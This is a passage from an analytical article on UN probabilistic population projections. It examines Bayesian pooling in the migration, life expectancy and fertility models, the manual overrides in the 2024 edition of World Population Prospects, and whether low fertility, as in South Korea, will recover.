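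A better check would group countries by their past volatility and calculate coverage for each group. Azose and Raftery break their results down by region, which helps only to the extent that stable and volatile countries are in different regions. With 197 countries and one held-out period, a group of 40 countries would give a coverage estimate for 95 per cent intervals with a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem.

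### Rwanda and rare shocks

Rwanda's migration record is calm except for the 1990s. Net emigration was very high when many people fled around the genocide of 1994, and net immigration was very high when many returned later in the decade. A forecaster has to decide whether the intervals should reflect the calm decades or the disaster. Azose and Raftery's model gives wide intervals.

This comes from assuming that shocks are normally distributed. Suppose 10 of a country's 11 shocks have a size of 1 per thousand and the other has a size of 30. The normal model estimates the variance from the average squared shock, so the one large shock accounts for nearly all of it and the standard deviation comes out at 9.1. With the settings used earlier, pooling lowers this estimate only to about 7.9.

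The usual remedy is a t distribution, which looks like the normal in the middle but makes extreme values more likely. With 3 degrees of freedom, which allows fairly frequent extremes, the best estimate of this country's scale is about 1.25. This estimate would be practically the same if the large shock had been 300 instead of 30, because under a t distribution such a shock is a rare event that provides almost no information about ordinary periods.

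| Interval for the next shock | Normal | t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±11.7 | ±2.0 |
| 95% | ±17.8 | ±4.0 |

The t distribution describes this country's history better, and Azose and Raftery found that it often gives the observed data a high likelihood. But in their tests, intervals from the normal model generally had better coverage. Many of the t-based intervals were far too narrow to cover the range of rates in a country's own record. Azose and Raftery kept the normal model because they considered reliable intervals more important than a high probability for each individual observation.

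Their choice makes sense for 80 and 95 per cent intervals, the ones most readers use, but it would be less suitable for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, the normal model gives a shock of 30 or more a probability of about 1 in 1,000, whereas the country has experienced one in 11 periods. The t distribution doesn't solve this problem, since with a scale of 1.25 it gives a probability of less than 1 in 5,000. Eleven shocks are too few to estimate how often disasters happen, and one could argue that this is where pooling would be most useful. The frequency of wars and mass flight in all countries is better evidence of Rwanda's future risk than its own record.

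Rwanda also shows a limitation in how the model treats the period after a shock. With persistence between 0 and 1, the expected rate stays on the same side of the long-run mean as the shock. After a mass exodus, the model therefore projects further emigration that gradually fades, although refugees often go home. A wide interval can include their return, but the middle of the forecast will lie on the wrong side of that mean.

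### Why a region needs more than its countries' forecasts

Many users want a forecast for a region, a trading bloc or the world. Adding up the simulated paths of the member countries gives one, but its interval is right only if the simulation reproduces how countries' forecast errors move together. Independent errors tend to cancel when they are added up, but errors from surprises that countries share cancel much less.

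Fosdick and Raftery (2014), in *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations*, fitted the UN's hierarchical fertility model to data from 1950 to 1990 and forecast the average total fertility rate of 22 world regions in each of the next four five-year periods. Earlier work had found the intervals for single countries to be about right, but the intervals for regions were too narrow when the model assumed that errors were independent between countries.

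| Regional outcomes inside, 1990–2010 | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 78% | 89% |
| Correlated errors | 75% | 84% | 94% |

The arithmetic is simple if a region has N countries of equal population, each with forecast variance s², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the regional average is then

s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

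With ten countries and no correlation between them, the variance of the regional average is a tenth of a single country's. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 37 per cent of a single country's, so the interval should be almost twice as wide as with no correlation. As more countries are added, this share falls toward the correlation ρ, not toward zero. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the interval for an average over very many countries is still about a third as wide as a single country's.

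No pair of countries has more than 11 forecast errors in common, and many have far fewer, which is too few to estimate each of these correlations separately. Fosdick and Raftery instead modelled the correlation from characteristics that don't change. When both countries have fewer than five children per woman, the correlation starts at 0.11. A shared border adds 0.26, membership of the same region adds 0.09, and a common colonial ruler after 1945 adds 0.05. Two neighbours in the same region therefore have a correlation of 0.46, but this falls to 0.13 if either has five or more children per woman.

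The size of the effect depends on how a region's population is divided among its countries. In Eastern Africa, where the largest of 18 countries has about a quarter of the women, correlation triples the variance of the regional average once all the countries have completed their fertility decline. In Northern America it adds only 10 per cent, since 90 per cent of the women live in one country. The forecasts for single countries don't change, because the correlations affect only how the simulated errors combine.

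The improvement in coverage is probably somewhat overstated, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which include the outcomes they used to check the intervals. The correction was also incomplete, since the 80 per cent intervals for 2000–2005 still contained only 64 per cent of regional outcomes.

Pooling shares information across countries only through their parameters. The model still treats their errors as independent, so it doesn't account for a recession or a change in family life that affects two countries in the same five years. Simulated countries do share any error in the estimated common centre, but with nearly 200 countries that error is small.

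The same problem arises within countries. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* tests several ways of forecasting fertility for regions in 47 countries. Treating regions as the UN model treats countries gave too little correlation between regions of the same country, even after the researchers added correlated errors. The best method multiplied the simulated national path by a slowly changing factor for each region, so unexpected changes in national fertility affect every region's forecast.

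Migration is harder because errors can be positively or negatively correlated between countries. The correlation should be negative for Mexico and the United States, but positive for the Baltic states, which tend to have good and bad years together. If two countries have equal populations and each has shocks with a standard deviation of 3 per thousand, the standard deviation of their combined rate is 2.1 if the shocks are independent, 1.5 if their correlation is −0.5 and 2.6 if it is +0.5. Assuming independence can therefore make a regional interval too wide if migrants mainly move within the region, or too narrow if they mainly enter and leave it.

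Azose and Raftery tried to build such correlations from fixed characteristics of country pairs, much as Fosdick and Raftery did for fertility, but found no significant improvement over independent errors. Welch and Raftery's flow model links senders and receivers automatically, since each simulated emigrant arrives somewhere as an immigrant. But it still draws departures from different countries independently, so it cannot represent a crisis that sends people from several countries to the same destination at once. This may be why its 95 per cent intervals contained 92 per cent of countries' total outflows but only 87 per cent of their total inflows, with the forecasts for Germany and Turkey among those that were too low.

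## Why does the United Nations override the model for some countries?

The 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects* was the first to project every country's migration with Azose and Raftery's pooled model. Before publication, the UN Population Division adjusted the migration results for 70 of the 237 countries and areas it covers, and constrained the life expectancy model for 80. Some of these changes deal with events that the models handle badly, such as a sudden flight of refugees. Others replace projections that the UN's analysts found implausible.

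The 2024 figures are still current. In October 2026 the UN Population Division presented that edition as its flagship report, and Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research, Technology, and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, a presentation to a UN commission, expected the next edition in mid-2027. The adjustments also carry over into other UN products. According to the UN Population Division's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions*, the national totals behind the UN's city projections follow the 2024 medium scenario, the UN's main projection.

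### Choosing which years to use

In the first of the ten steps in its migration procedure, the UN fitted the model to annual net migration rates from 1950 to 2023. This gave 74 observations per country, instead of the 12 five-year ones in Azose and Raftery's study. The information does not increase in proportion to the number of observations, because few countries count the people who enter and leave. For many of the others, the UN Population Division corrects two censuses for people they missed, then estimates migration by subtracting the growth due to births and deaths from the total population growth between them. If the censuses are ten years apart and the correction to one is wrong by 1 per cent of the population, the estimated migration rate is wrong by about 1 per thousand a year. For some countries the annual figures also depend on interpolation between population benchmarks, which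 makes migration look smoother than it was and probably raises the estimated persistence.

The second step limits the years used for 42 places. The UN says it does this because a country's estimated long-run mean depends on the period chosen, and because a large movement at the end of the record strongly affects the projection. For nine of the 42, it drops only the last year or two. Germany's period, for example, ends in 2021, just before Ukrainian refugees arrived. Poland's runs from 2000 to 2021, so it also leaves out the communist decades, when the state restricted emigration. A demographer could defend both choices without knowing what the model would project.

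Other choices are harder to understand. The UN fitted Brazil to 1962–1977, Guatemala to 1950–1964 and Ecuador to 1950–1982, which leaves out more than 40 years of recent migration in each country. The methodology report gives conflicts and political or economic change as general reasons for choosing a period, but does not explain these three choices.

A short period also makes the model pull a country more strongly toward the others. Brazil's 16 years contain 15 pairs of successive observations, compared with 73 in the full record. If persistence and the size of the shocks stay the same, the sampling variance of the country's own estimate becomes almost five times as large. A country with an own-data weight of 0.83 on the full record would then have a weight of 0.50. An analyst who picks a short period because it is more typical of the country therefore gets a projection that depends more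 on the rest of the world.

### Refugees who are expected to go home

In the third step, the UN sets a year by which migration should return to a normal level in 28 places. In 17 of them, it also assumes that two-thirds of recent refugees will have gone home by then. The year is 2026 for Ukraine and 13 others, including Poland, Germany and Jordan, and 2027 for Chad, Egypt and Sudan. The UN draws a straight line from the 2023 rate to the expected rate in the target year and adjusts the simulated paths to follow it.

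After a large inflow or outflow, an autoregressive model predicts more movement in the same direction. The override corrects this flaw, which was described earlier for Rwanda. Suppose a country of 10 million people takes in 300,000 refugees in one year, a rate of 30 per thousand. With a long-run mean of zero and an annual persistence of 0.8, the model predicts about 590,000 more immigrants over the next three years. If two-thirds of the refugees go home instead, the country loses 200,000 people. The two forecasts differ by almost 8 per cent of the population.

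The UN Population Division cites two pieces of evidence for its assumption that two-thirds of refugees return within five years. The first is that half of the world's refugees at the end of 2018 had spent five years or less in exile. This is weak evidence about returns, since everyone in that count was still in exile, and the median time in exile has ranged from 4 to 14 years since 1991. The second, a 2024 analysis by Susmann and Raftery of 35 countries with refugee crises, is more relevant and supports the assumption. But Ukrainians who left in 2022 would have only about four years to return by the 2026 target, and a forecaster can't use an average over past crises to predict when a particular war will end.

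### Setting the long-run rate by hand

In the fourth step, the UN simulated 2,000 migration paths for each country up to 2100. Its analysts then reviewed the medians. In 32 places, they judged the long-run level too far from what they expected given the country's history, and in the fifth step they replaced it with their own rate.

| Place | Net migration rate set by the UN, per thousand | Years |
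|---|---|---|
| Mexico | −0.80 | 2024–2100 |
| Philippines | −1.00 | 2040–2100 |
| Martinique | −2.00 | 2040–2100 |
| Ecuador | −0.12 | 2050–2100 |
| Argentina | +0.01 | 2035–2100 |
| Each of six Gulf states | +0.50 | 2030–2100 |
| Curaçao | +2.00 | 2030–2100 |

The medium scenario uses the median path for migration, so setting the median largely determines the main projection. For Mexico, the chosen rate applies to every projected year, so the model has almost no influence on the country's central migration forecast. The methodology report nevertheless uses Mexico for its graphs of the model's simulated migration. Ecuador received all three kinds of adjustment: a chosen period, a return to normal by 2030 and a fixed rate from 2050.

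All 32 rates lie within 2 per thousand of zero, and they average about −0.4. The analysts therefore expected little net migration almost everywhere in the long run, much as the model projects. The tables give the new rates but not the ones they replaced, so we can't tell whether the analysts moved a country closer to zero or further away.

The rate set for the six Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) shows how much an override can matter. In an earlier example, a country's own estimate was 20 per thousand and its pooled mean was 8.8. Over the 70 years from 2030, net immigration of 8.8 per thousand would by itself increase a population by about 85 per cent, while the Gulf states' rate of 0.5 per thousand would increase it by less than 4 per cent. Giving the six states the same rate amounts to complete pooling within a small group, at a level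 that the analysts chose rather than estimated from the group's data.

### What happens to the intervals

An override of the median also has to do something with the other simulated paths. The UN Population Division describes multiplying each path by a ratio:

adjusted rate = simulated rate × (chosen median/original median)

This changes the interval's width as well as its centre. In the manual for bayesMig, the software the UN used, Azose and colleagues describe a different method. They say the software's functions for changing medians, which are intended for expert analysts, add the same amount to every path. The table applies both methods to an invented country where an analyst lowers the median from 5 to 0.5 per thousand.

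| | Lower end of 80% interval | Median | Upper end of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original projection | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Multiplied by a ratio | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shifted by a constant | −9.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The ratio makes the interval ten times narrower, although the analyst has said only that the median was too high. When the original and chosen medians have opposite signs, the ratio also reverses the sign of every path. If an analyst changes a median from −0.5 to +1, a path with net emigration of 4 per thousand becomes one with net immigration of 8. Refugee adjustments can easily require such a change of sign, since a host country's projection may have to switch from further arrivals to departures. Shifting avoids both problems but keeps a spread that the model calculated around a level the analyst has rejected.

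### Caps on the Gulf states and the final balance

The sixth step caps migration rates in the six Gulf states to stop simulated populations from growing without end. The ninth adds limits on the number of net migrants per year.

| | Limit on the rate, per thousand | Limit on net migrants per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 26.8 | 58,000 |
| Kuwait | 67.5 | 330,000 |
| Oman | 56.9 | 451,000 |
| Qatar | 70 | 295,000 |
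| Saudi Arabia | 16.1 | 543,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 73 | 1,135,000 |

The UN Population Division describes the first set as limits on cumulative migration but doesn't say over how many years. They appear to be annual limits, because dividing the second limit by the first gives a population of 34 million for Saudi Arabia and 4.9 million for Kuwait, both close to the actual figures.

The UN based the rate limits on past fluctuations and on the 95th percentile of the unconstrained paths. A limit at exactly that percentile would leave the median and the 80 per cent interval unchanged and lower only the top of the 95 per cent interval. Such a limit is much milder than setting the median at 0.5. If the fifth step did scale all the paths down with the median, few of them would come near these limits after 2030.

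The seventh step reruns the projections with the new constraints, the eighth converts rates into numbers of migrants, and the tenth feeds those numbers into the population projections. The ninth step makes world net migration add up to zero, as Azose and Raftery's correction does, but in stages. It first balances the countries outside a group of 12 linked by labour migration, then the 12, and finally all countries. The 12 are the six Gulf states and Bangladesh, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines. When a simulated boom brings more workers to the Gulf, the correction therefore applies first to the countries that send many of them, a link the original model lacks.

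Balancing also makes some of the chosen rates look oddly precise. Argentina's +0.01 per thousand is about 450 people a year in a country of about 45 million. In Azose and Raftery's tests, the correction was usually below 0.2 per thousand. That is small for most purposes, but it can be up to 20 times Argentina's rate.

### The life expectancy model

The UN's life expectancy model pools something other than a long-run level. Life expectancy has risen in nearly every country, so there is no fixed mean to return to. The model instead describes how quickly it rises. For women, the expected annual gain at a life expectancy of ℓ years is

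gain(ℓ) = k × A(ℓ) + (z − k) × B(ℓ)

A and B are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. A rises first, as better hygiene, nutrition and vaccination reduce deaths among children, and raises the gain toward k. B rises later, when most remaining deaths come from diseases of old age, and moves the gain from k to its long-run value z. Four other parameters, Δ1 to Δ4, set the life expectancies at which these changes happen. The model draws each country's six parameters from distributions shared by all countries, and adds a random disturbance to the gain each year.

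A second model projects the gap in life expectancy between women and men, which the UN subtracts from women's life expectancy to get men's. The gap widens at low life expectancies and starts to narrow when women's life expectancy reaches about 75. An extended version allows for HIV in 60 countries. The UN also leaves the COVID-19 years out of the fit. For five countries with recent crises, including Syria and Türkiye, it blends the first two projected years into the longer trend.

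Partial pooling matters most for stages of the rise in life expectancy that a country hasn't reached. A country where female life expectancy is 60 has no data on how quickly its life expectancy rises above 80, so the model estimates its Δ4 and z almost entirely from other countries' data. A country's own data can also distort its projection. The UN Population Division found that a rapid recent fall in child mortality led to unreasonably optimistic projections in some countries, and a long stagnation led to pessimistic ones in others.

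United Nations analysts judged the projections too high in 56 places, including Nigeria, Brazil and Qatar, and too low in 24, including Kenya, Hungary and Japan. To correct this, they put a ceiling or a floor on four of the parameters (Δ3, Δ4, k and z), generally based on the upper quartile of the values for the best performers in the region. In Afghanistan, for example, the ceiling on z is 0.1188 years of life expectancy per calendar year, compared with the model's usual ceiling of 0.1326. That difference alone amounts to about one year of life expectancy by 2100. In Hungary, the floor on z is 0.1082, which means that women's life expectancy should rise by at least eight years by 2100.

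This is also a form of pooling, toward a smaller and more similar group. The Philippines and Viet Nam have exactly the same four floors, as expected if both take them from the same regional leaders. But using floors is cruder than the partial pooling in the main model. A floor has no effect on a country already above it, and it overrides any evidence for a lower value, however strong. The leaders also influence the other countries without being affected by those countries' records.

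The pattern of corrections suggests that the world distribution fits some regions badly. Twenty-two of the 56 projections judged too high were for countries in sub-Saharan Africa. If the countries were exchangeable, a forecaster wouldn't expect so many corrections in the same direction in one region. A regional level in the model could serve the same purpose as these corrections while estimating from the data how much regions differ.

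The analysts also wanted to avoid projections in which countries that now lag behind become leaders by 2100. This reason is less convincing, because such reversals do happen. Around 1950, Japanese women had a lower life expectancy than women in most of western Europe, but by the mid-1980s theirs was the highest in the world.

### Small places that only borrow

In its life expectancy and fertility models, the UN estimates the shared distributions from only those places with at least 90,000 inhabitants, then uses them as priors for smaller places. A small island's projection therefore draws on data from larger places, but the island's own data don't affect any other place's projection.

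The rule protects the larger countries. The model counts every place equally, so several dozen tiny territories with erratic records could otherwise distort the estimated centre and spread. But the small places may get a prior that is too narrow for them. Suppose, in the simpler normal model from earlier sections, that larger countries have a between-country spread of 4, small places have a true spread of 10, and a small place's own estimate has a sampling variance of 20.5. The small place's own data get a weight of 0.44 with the larger countries' spread, but would get 0.83 with a spread estimated from small places.

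At least eight of the 80 places with corrected life expectancies are this small, including Tokelau, Nauru and Monaco, so the analysts did not always accept projections that drew on worldwide data. For migration, the methodology report says the model was fitted to all countries and doesn't mention a population threshold, although bayesMig can exclude places in the same way.

### Repairs or untested judgement?

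One can read the overrides as corrections to a model that treats all countries as exchangeable when some, such as the Gulf states and countries with recent refugee movements, clearly are not. The pooled model leaves out relevant information about these countries, and a forecaster with no formal way to include it does better to make a rough correction than none.

The other reading is that the UN replaced a tested rule with untested judgement. The forecasting errors and coverage reported for Azose and Raftery's model come from the version without overrides. Nobody can test what the analysts would have decided in 2000, because today's analysts know what happened next. The problem is worse because the UN set its 32 long-run rates after looking at the medians, so analysts did not correct a projection that happened to match their expectations, even if it matched for the wrong reasons. Correcting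 only surprising results moves the published projections toward what the analysts already believed.

Both readings are right about some of the adjustments. The refugee returns have a clear mechanism and some evidence from past crises, and the periods chosen for Poland and Germany are reasonable. It is much harder to justify fixing a country's rate until 2100 with no published argument, or fitting Guatemala to 15 years that ended in 1964. The UN Population Division says that any long-range migration assumption is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect", which supports modest central forecasts and, even more strongly, wide intervals.

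An informative prior would use the same expertise without overriding the data. Suppose the model gives a hypothetical country a long-run mean of −3 per thousand with a standard deviation of 2, while an expert with separate evidence expects −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. Combining the two with Bayes' theorem gives a mean of about −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The UN's override instead sets the median at exactly the expert's −0.8, and the ratio method reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, which is smaller than either the expert's or the model's.

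Another option is to improve the model for every country at once. *Bringing Age Back In* (2024) separates net migration into arrivals and departures and allows for changes in countries' age structure, which narrows end-of-century intervals for most countries. Researchers can test this change on past data because it follows the same rule everywhere. In the tests described earlier, however, adjusting for age barely improved accuracy, and the model would still not account for the fact that refugees are likely to go home or that oil states recruit temporary workers.

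Readers could judge the overrides better if the UN published each default projection next to its replacement, with a reason for the change. Azose and colleagues explain that bayesMig can use the 2024 edition's data, plot the original medians and shift them to match the UN's published figures. Outsiders can use the size of each shift to estimate how far a country's projection moved, although it also includes the effects of balancing. Once the next edition appears, researchers can compare the original and published projections with what happened, starting with the refugee returns that the UN expected by 2026.

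## What happens when the common centre itself is disputed, as with fertility?

The exact position of the common centre matters little for migration, because moving it by almost 2 per thousand would change few forecasts. With fertility, a few tenths of a child per woman make a large difference. A population without migration needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.6, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the last, and at 1.2 it is more than 40 per cent smaller. Demographers disagree about the level at which fertility will settle in low-fertility countries, and the UN has changed its assumption several times.

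### A pooled curve for the decline

The UN model divides the history of fertility into three phases: high fertility before any lasting decline, the decline itself, and low fertility afterwards. It leaves out the first phase because fertility has begun to fall in every country. For the decline, Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe the change from one five-year period to the next as

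next rate = latest rate − expected fall + random shock

The expected fall depends on the latest rate, f, through the difference between two S-shaped curves:

expected fall = d_c × [S(f, m₃, Δ₃) − S(f, m₁, Δ₁)]

S(f, m, Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−2 ln 9 × (f − m)/Δ))

m₃ = Δ₄ + Δ₃/2 and m₁ = Δ₄ + Δ₃ + Δ₂ + Δ₁/2

Each curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of width Δ centred on m. As fertility drops, the decline speeds up over the first Δ₁ children, stays near its maximum pace d_c over the next Δ₂, slows over Δ₃ and has almost stopped when fertility reaches Δ₄. If d_c is 0.8 and Δ₁ to Δ₄ are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, the expected five-year fall is 0.08 at 6.5 children per woman, 0.77 at 4, 0.40 at 2.5 and 0.08 at 1.5.

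The model pools all five parameters across countries. In five-year data, a country has at most 11 observed falls from which to estimate them, and only a few if it is early in its decline. *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the model, estimated that the fall peaked at about one child per five years in Thailand and 0.4 in India. For Mozambique, which was still early in its decline, the 95 per cent interval for the peak ran from about 0.3 to 0.8.

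Pooling these curves treats a decline that began in 1960 as interchangeable with one that began in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, find that later transitions were substantially faster than earlier ones, so the starting date helps predict the pace. A curve learned from all past declines may be too slow for the countries that started most recently. However, Mozambique's decline started late and was slow, and the pooled model fitted it better than the three fixed curves from which UN analysts had previously chosen.

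The curve also contains an assumption about where the decline stops. Alkema and colleagues restricted Δ₄ to between 1 and 2.5 children and set the expected fall to zero for any rate below 1. In their simulations, a country's rate of 0.8 can fall further only through random shocks. In its 2024 edition, the UN also keeps simulated paths from dropping below 0.5.

### From 2.1 children to 1.62

After the decline, the model switches to the migration model's autoregressive equation. Alkema and colleagues gave all countries the same long-run mean, persistence and standard deviation of shocks. They fixed the mean, μ, at 2.1 and estimated the persistence (0.906) and the standard deviation (0.09) from 52 five-year changes in the 20 countries that had reached this phase. This is complete pooling around a centre chosen in advance. With a persistence of 0.906, a country's distance from 2.1 halves in about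 35 years. Italy's median projection rose from 1.38 in 2005–2010 to 1.76 by mid-century and 1.97 by 2100.

The data gave the figure of 2.1 rather weak support. Fertility in the 20 countries tended to rise, and faster from lower levels, but only the United States had returned to replacement, from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s. A rise from a low level doesn't show where it will stop. At a rate of 1.4, the fitted equation gives an expected increase of 0.066 over five years, but a long-run mean of 1.7 with a persistence of 0.78 gives the same increase.

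The UN Population Division's 2024 methodology report says that revisions up to and including 2010 assumed long-run fertility of 1.85 children per woman, but this can't be right for the 2010 revision. Alkema and colleagues describe 1.85 as the rule in the 2008 revision, under which falling rates stopped at 1.85 and lower ones rose by 0.05 every five years until they reached it. Raftery and colleagues report that the UN used the median from the new model in the 2010 revision, which raised projections for Europe above the old limit. The National University of Singapore (2019), where Alkema worked, also lists the 2010 revision as the first to use the method, as does the UN's 2024 report a few pages earlier.

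The sentence about 1.85 therefore probably describes the revisions just before 2010. The mistake is easy to make because the two rules give similar results for decades. For Italy in 2045–2050, the old rule gave 1.74 and the new model gave 1.76. The 1.85 figure doesn't apply to all the earlier revisions either, since UN targets in the mid-1990s were close to replacement level, according to figures collected by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB).

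| UN revision | Assumed long-run fertility |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.08 in more developed countries, 2.10 in less developed ones (averages for 2045–2050) |
| 1998 | 1.82 and 2.06 (same groups and period) |
| 2008 | 1.85 for most countries |
| 2010 | 2.1, approached slowly |
| 2024 | A separate level for each country, averaging 1.62 in 2100 among those past the decline |

In 2012, Basten, Coleman and Gu objected to the 2010 assumption, arguing that nothing justified assuming a return toward replacement fertility in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. The national statistical agencies projected lower rates than the UN, surveys showed no desire for more children, and most of the evidence for recovery came from Europe.

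Raftery and colleagues didn't fully accept this criticism, but they changed the model so that the data could answer it. Each country now has its own long-run mean and persistence:

μ_c ~ N(λ, τ²), cut off at 0

φ_c ~ N(φ̄, σ_φ²), cut off at 0 and 1

The prior for the common centre, λ, is uniform from 0 to 2.1. It is capped at 2.1, the replacement level, because all the critics thought that value was too high. The between-country spread, τ, can be anything up to 0.318. The average persistence, φ̄, has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and its spread, σ_φ, has a uniform prior from 0 to 0.289. Unlike the migration model, the fertility model pools persistence, and it gives every country the same shock variance.

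They fitted the model to the 21 countries that had reached the last phase by 2010. The posterior for λ almost ruled out values below 1.6, and projections for most of the countries, such as the Netherlands, barely changed. Only Singapore's changed substantially, with its long-run level falling from 2.1 to 1.5. Singapore was also the only one of the five disputed East Asian economies in the data, so the one direct test supported the critics.

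The 21 countries had supplied only 54 five-year changes, an average of fewer than three each. Raftery and colleagues estimated shocks of 0.10 and a persistence of 0.89 for the version with a fixed centre. With those values, the weight formula gives an average country's own record a weight of at most 0.24, at the largest spread the prior allows. For a country that had only just entered the phase, the "country-specific" level came mostly from the other countries.

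By 2024, the pool had grown to 39 countries and territories. The UN reports that the pool's mean is 1.62 children per woman in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85, so the old fixed target is now at the upper end of the range. The change shows the risk of fixing a centre in advance. Under the 2011 model, any one country's fertility in the distant future had a 95 per cent probability of lying between 1.68 and 2.52, but the UN's 2024 average for the whole group was below that range.

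### A pool selected for its recoveries

A country joins the last phase only after its five-year average fertility has risen twice in a row from below 2 children per woman. The UN therefore estimates the common centre from places where fertility has already partly recovered. Thirty-one of the 39 places are European. The others are Australia, Barbados, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Cuba, Japan and the United States. South Korea has never qualified. Singapore and the United Kingdom were in the 2011 pool but are missing from the 2024 list, probably because the UN has revised its estimates of their past fertility or now calculates the averages differently. Singapore had been the strongest evidence in the pool that long-run levels can differ between countries.

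The entry rule also affects the data from countries that do qualify. Their record in the last phase begins between the two rises the rule requires, so its first change is always an increase. In the 2011 data, the rule alone guaranteed that at least 20 of the 52 changes were increases.

An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose fertility in low-fertility countries drifts at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and its five-year changes have a standard deviation of 0.09. The changes that the rule requires to be positive will then average 0.07. If they make up 20 of the 52 changes in the pool, the average change in the pool will be about +0.03, although the true average is zero. If all the countries are near 1.6, a forecaster who fixes the centre at 2.1 will estimate a persistence of about 0.94 and project that a country at 1.4 will reach about 1.85 in 90 years. The real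 data showed a stronger tendency to rise than this, so selection can't explain all of it, but may explain a good part.

This bias shrinks as records get longer, because countries stay in the pool once they join and their later declines count too. In the United States, the one example of a full recovery in 2011, fertility has since dropped to about 1.6. Such declines probably explain why the mean fell to 1.62 even though every country in the group had once recovered.

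The bias from leaving out countries that never recovered doesn't shrink in the same way. Such a country has no data from the recovery phase, so its own data get zero weight and its long-run level comes entirely from the shared distribution. Its simulated paths also enter that phase easily. The historical rule requires two successive rises, but Alkema and colleagues let a simulated path switch after one, once fertility has dropped to about the level where the decline stops. When the expected fall is close to zero, random shocks make a rise about as likely as a further drop, so roughly seven paths in eight switch within 15 years.

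If the 39 places have long-run levels that average 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.15, adding ten places without a recovery, each with a level of 1.0, would lower the centre only to about 1.5 but nearly double the standard deviation, to 0.29. The chance of a long-run level of 1.0 or less would rise from practically zero to about 1 in 20. For a country like South Korea, the wider spread would matter at least as much as the lower centre.

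The UN can reasonably defend its rule on the grounds that a country where fertility is still falling hasn't yet shown where it will settle, so its latest rate shouldn't be treated as its long-run level. The UN also says it projects continued low fertility in the near future for countries with a long period of low rates and no sign of an increase. But uncertainty about where these countries will settle is a reason to give them a wider distribution than the one estimated from countries where fertility recovered.

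### South Korea

South Korea's fertility rate has been near or below 1.3 since 2001. The UN's 2010 revision projected a recovery, while the country's own statistical agency projected lower rates. We can estimate the size of the error by applying the published equation to South Korea's recorded rates, with the persistence of 0.89. In the table, we restart the projection from each new five-year average, much as successive UN revisions did, and compare the result with the actual rate in 2020–2025. These are our recalculations, not the UN's published figures, and they simplify the model slightly by starting the recovery phase immediately.

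| Start of projection | Rate at start | Projected for 2020–2025, centre 2.1 | Projected for 2020–2025, centre 1.62 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 1.2 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 0.8 |
| 2010–2015 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.8 |
| 2015–2020 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.8 |

Every projection rises, but fertility ended below the starting point of each one. The intervals would not have helped much. For the first row, with a centre of 2.1 and shocks of 0.10, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.16 to 1.77.

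The assumed centre explains only part of this failure. The projection in the first row was 0.67 too high. A constant rate of 1.2 would still have been 0.4 too high, so reversion toward 2.1 added about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from a further fall in fertility, which is nearly impossible under the model's assumption that the decline is almost over at such low rates. Even a centre of 1.0 would have given a projection of 1.14, which is still too high.

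The centre matters much more for the end of the century. If South Korea's fertility rate starts at 0.8 in 2020–2025, the same equation gives about 1.5 by 2100 if the long-run level is 1.62, and just under 1.0 if it is 1.0. The choice between these two levels does not depend on South Korea's own record.

South Korea's fertility rate has risen for a second year but is still only around 0.8, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). Two annual rises don't satisfy a rule based on five-year averages, so the country probably can't join the pool before the 2030s. If it did join, its very low rate would pull the common centre down, but only after that rate had begun to recover.

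Singapore is a reason not to rely too much on the 2014 correction. The revised model lowered Singapore's long-run fertility level to 1.5, which still implied a recovery. Aris reports that the rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.97 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025, despite large payments to parents. The lower centre reduced the error, but the model still got the direction wrong.

### Will fertility recover?

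The UN bases its assumption on rises that many countries in Europe and East Asia have experienced, although it acknowledges that they are not universal. One reason to expect a rise is purely a matter of timing. When women postpone births, fewer babies arrive in the years of postponement even if each woman eventually has as many children as before. John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a simple correction in 1998:

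rate without postponement = observed rate/(1 − annual increase in the average age at birth)

If the average age at childbearing rises by 0.1 years each year and the observed fertility rate is 1.35, the corrected rate is 1.5. The observed rate should return to about 1.5 once postponement stops, but this effect gives no reason to expect a further rise to 2.1.

Another argument was that very high levels of development reverse the decline in fertility. Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari reported such a reversal in 2009, and Alkema and colleagues cited it in support of Italy's projected recovery. More recently, according to a summary by the research institute IIASA, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois have challenged the widespread belief that fertility will recover as countries continue to develop.

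In 2006, Lutz also helped propose the low-fertility trap, the hypothesis that low fertility can sustain itself. Under this hypothesis, smaller generations have fewer potential mothers, people who grow up among small families come to want small families, and young adults may delay having children if they expect to earn less than they need for the life they want. The first mechanism reduces the number of births without necessarily changing births per woman, but the other two could lower births per woman. If they do, a country's long-run mean falls the longer its fertility stays low. The UN equation can't represent this because each country's μ_c stays fixed throughout a simulated path.

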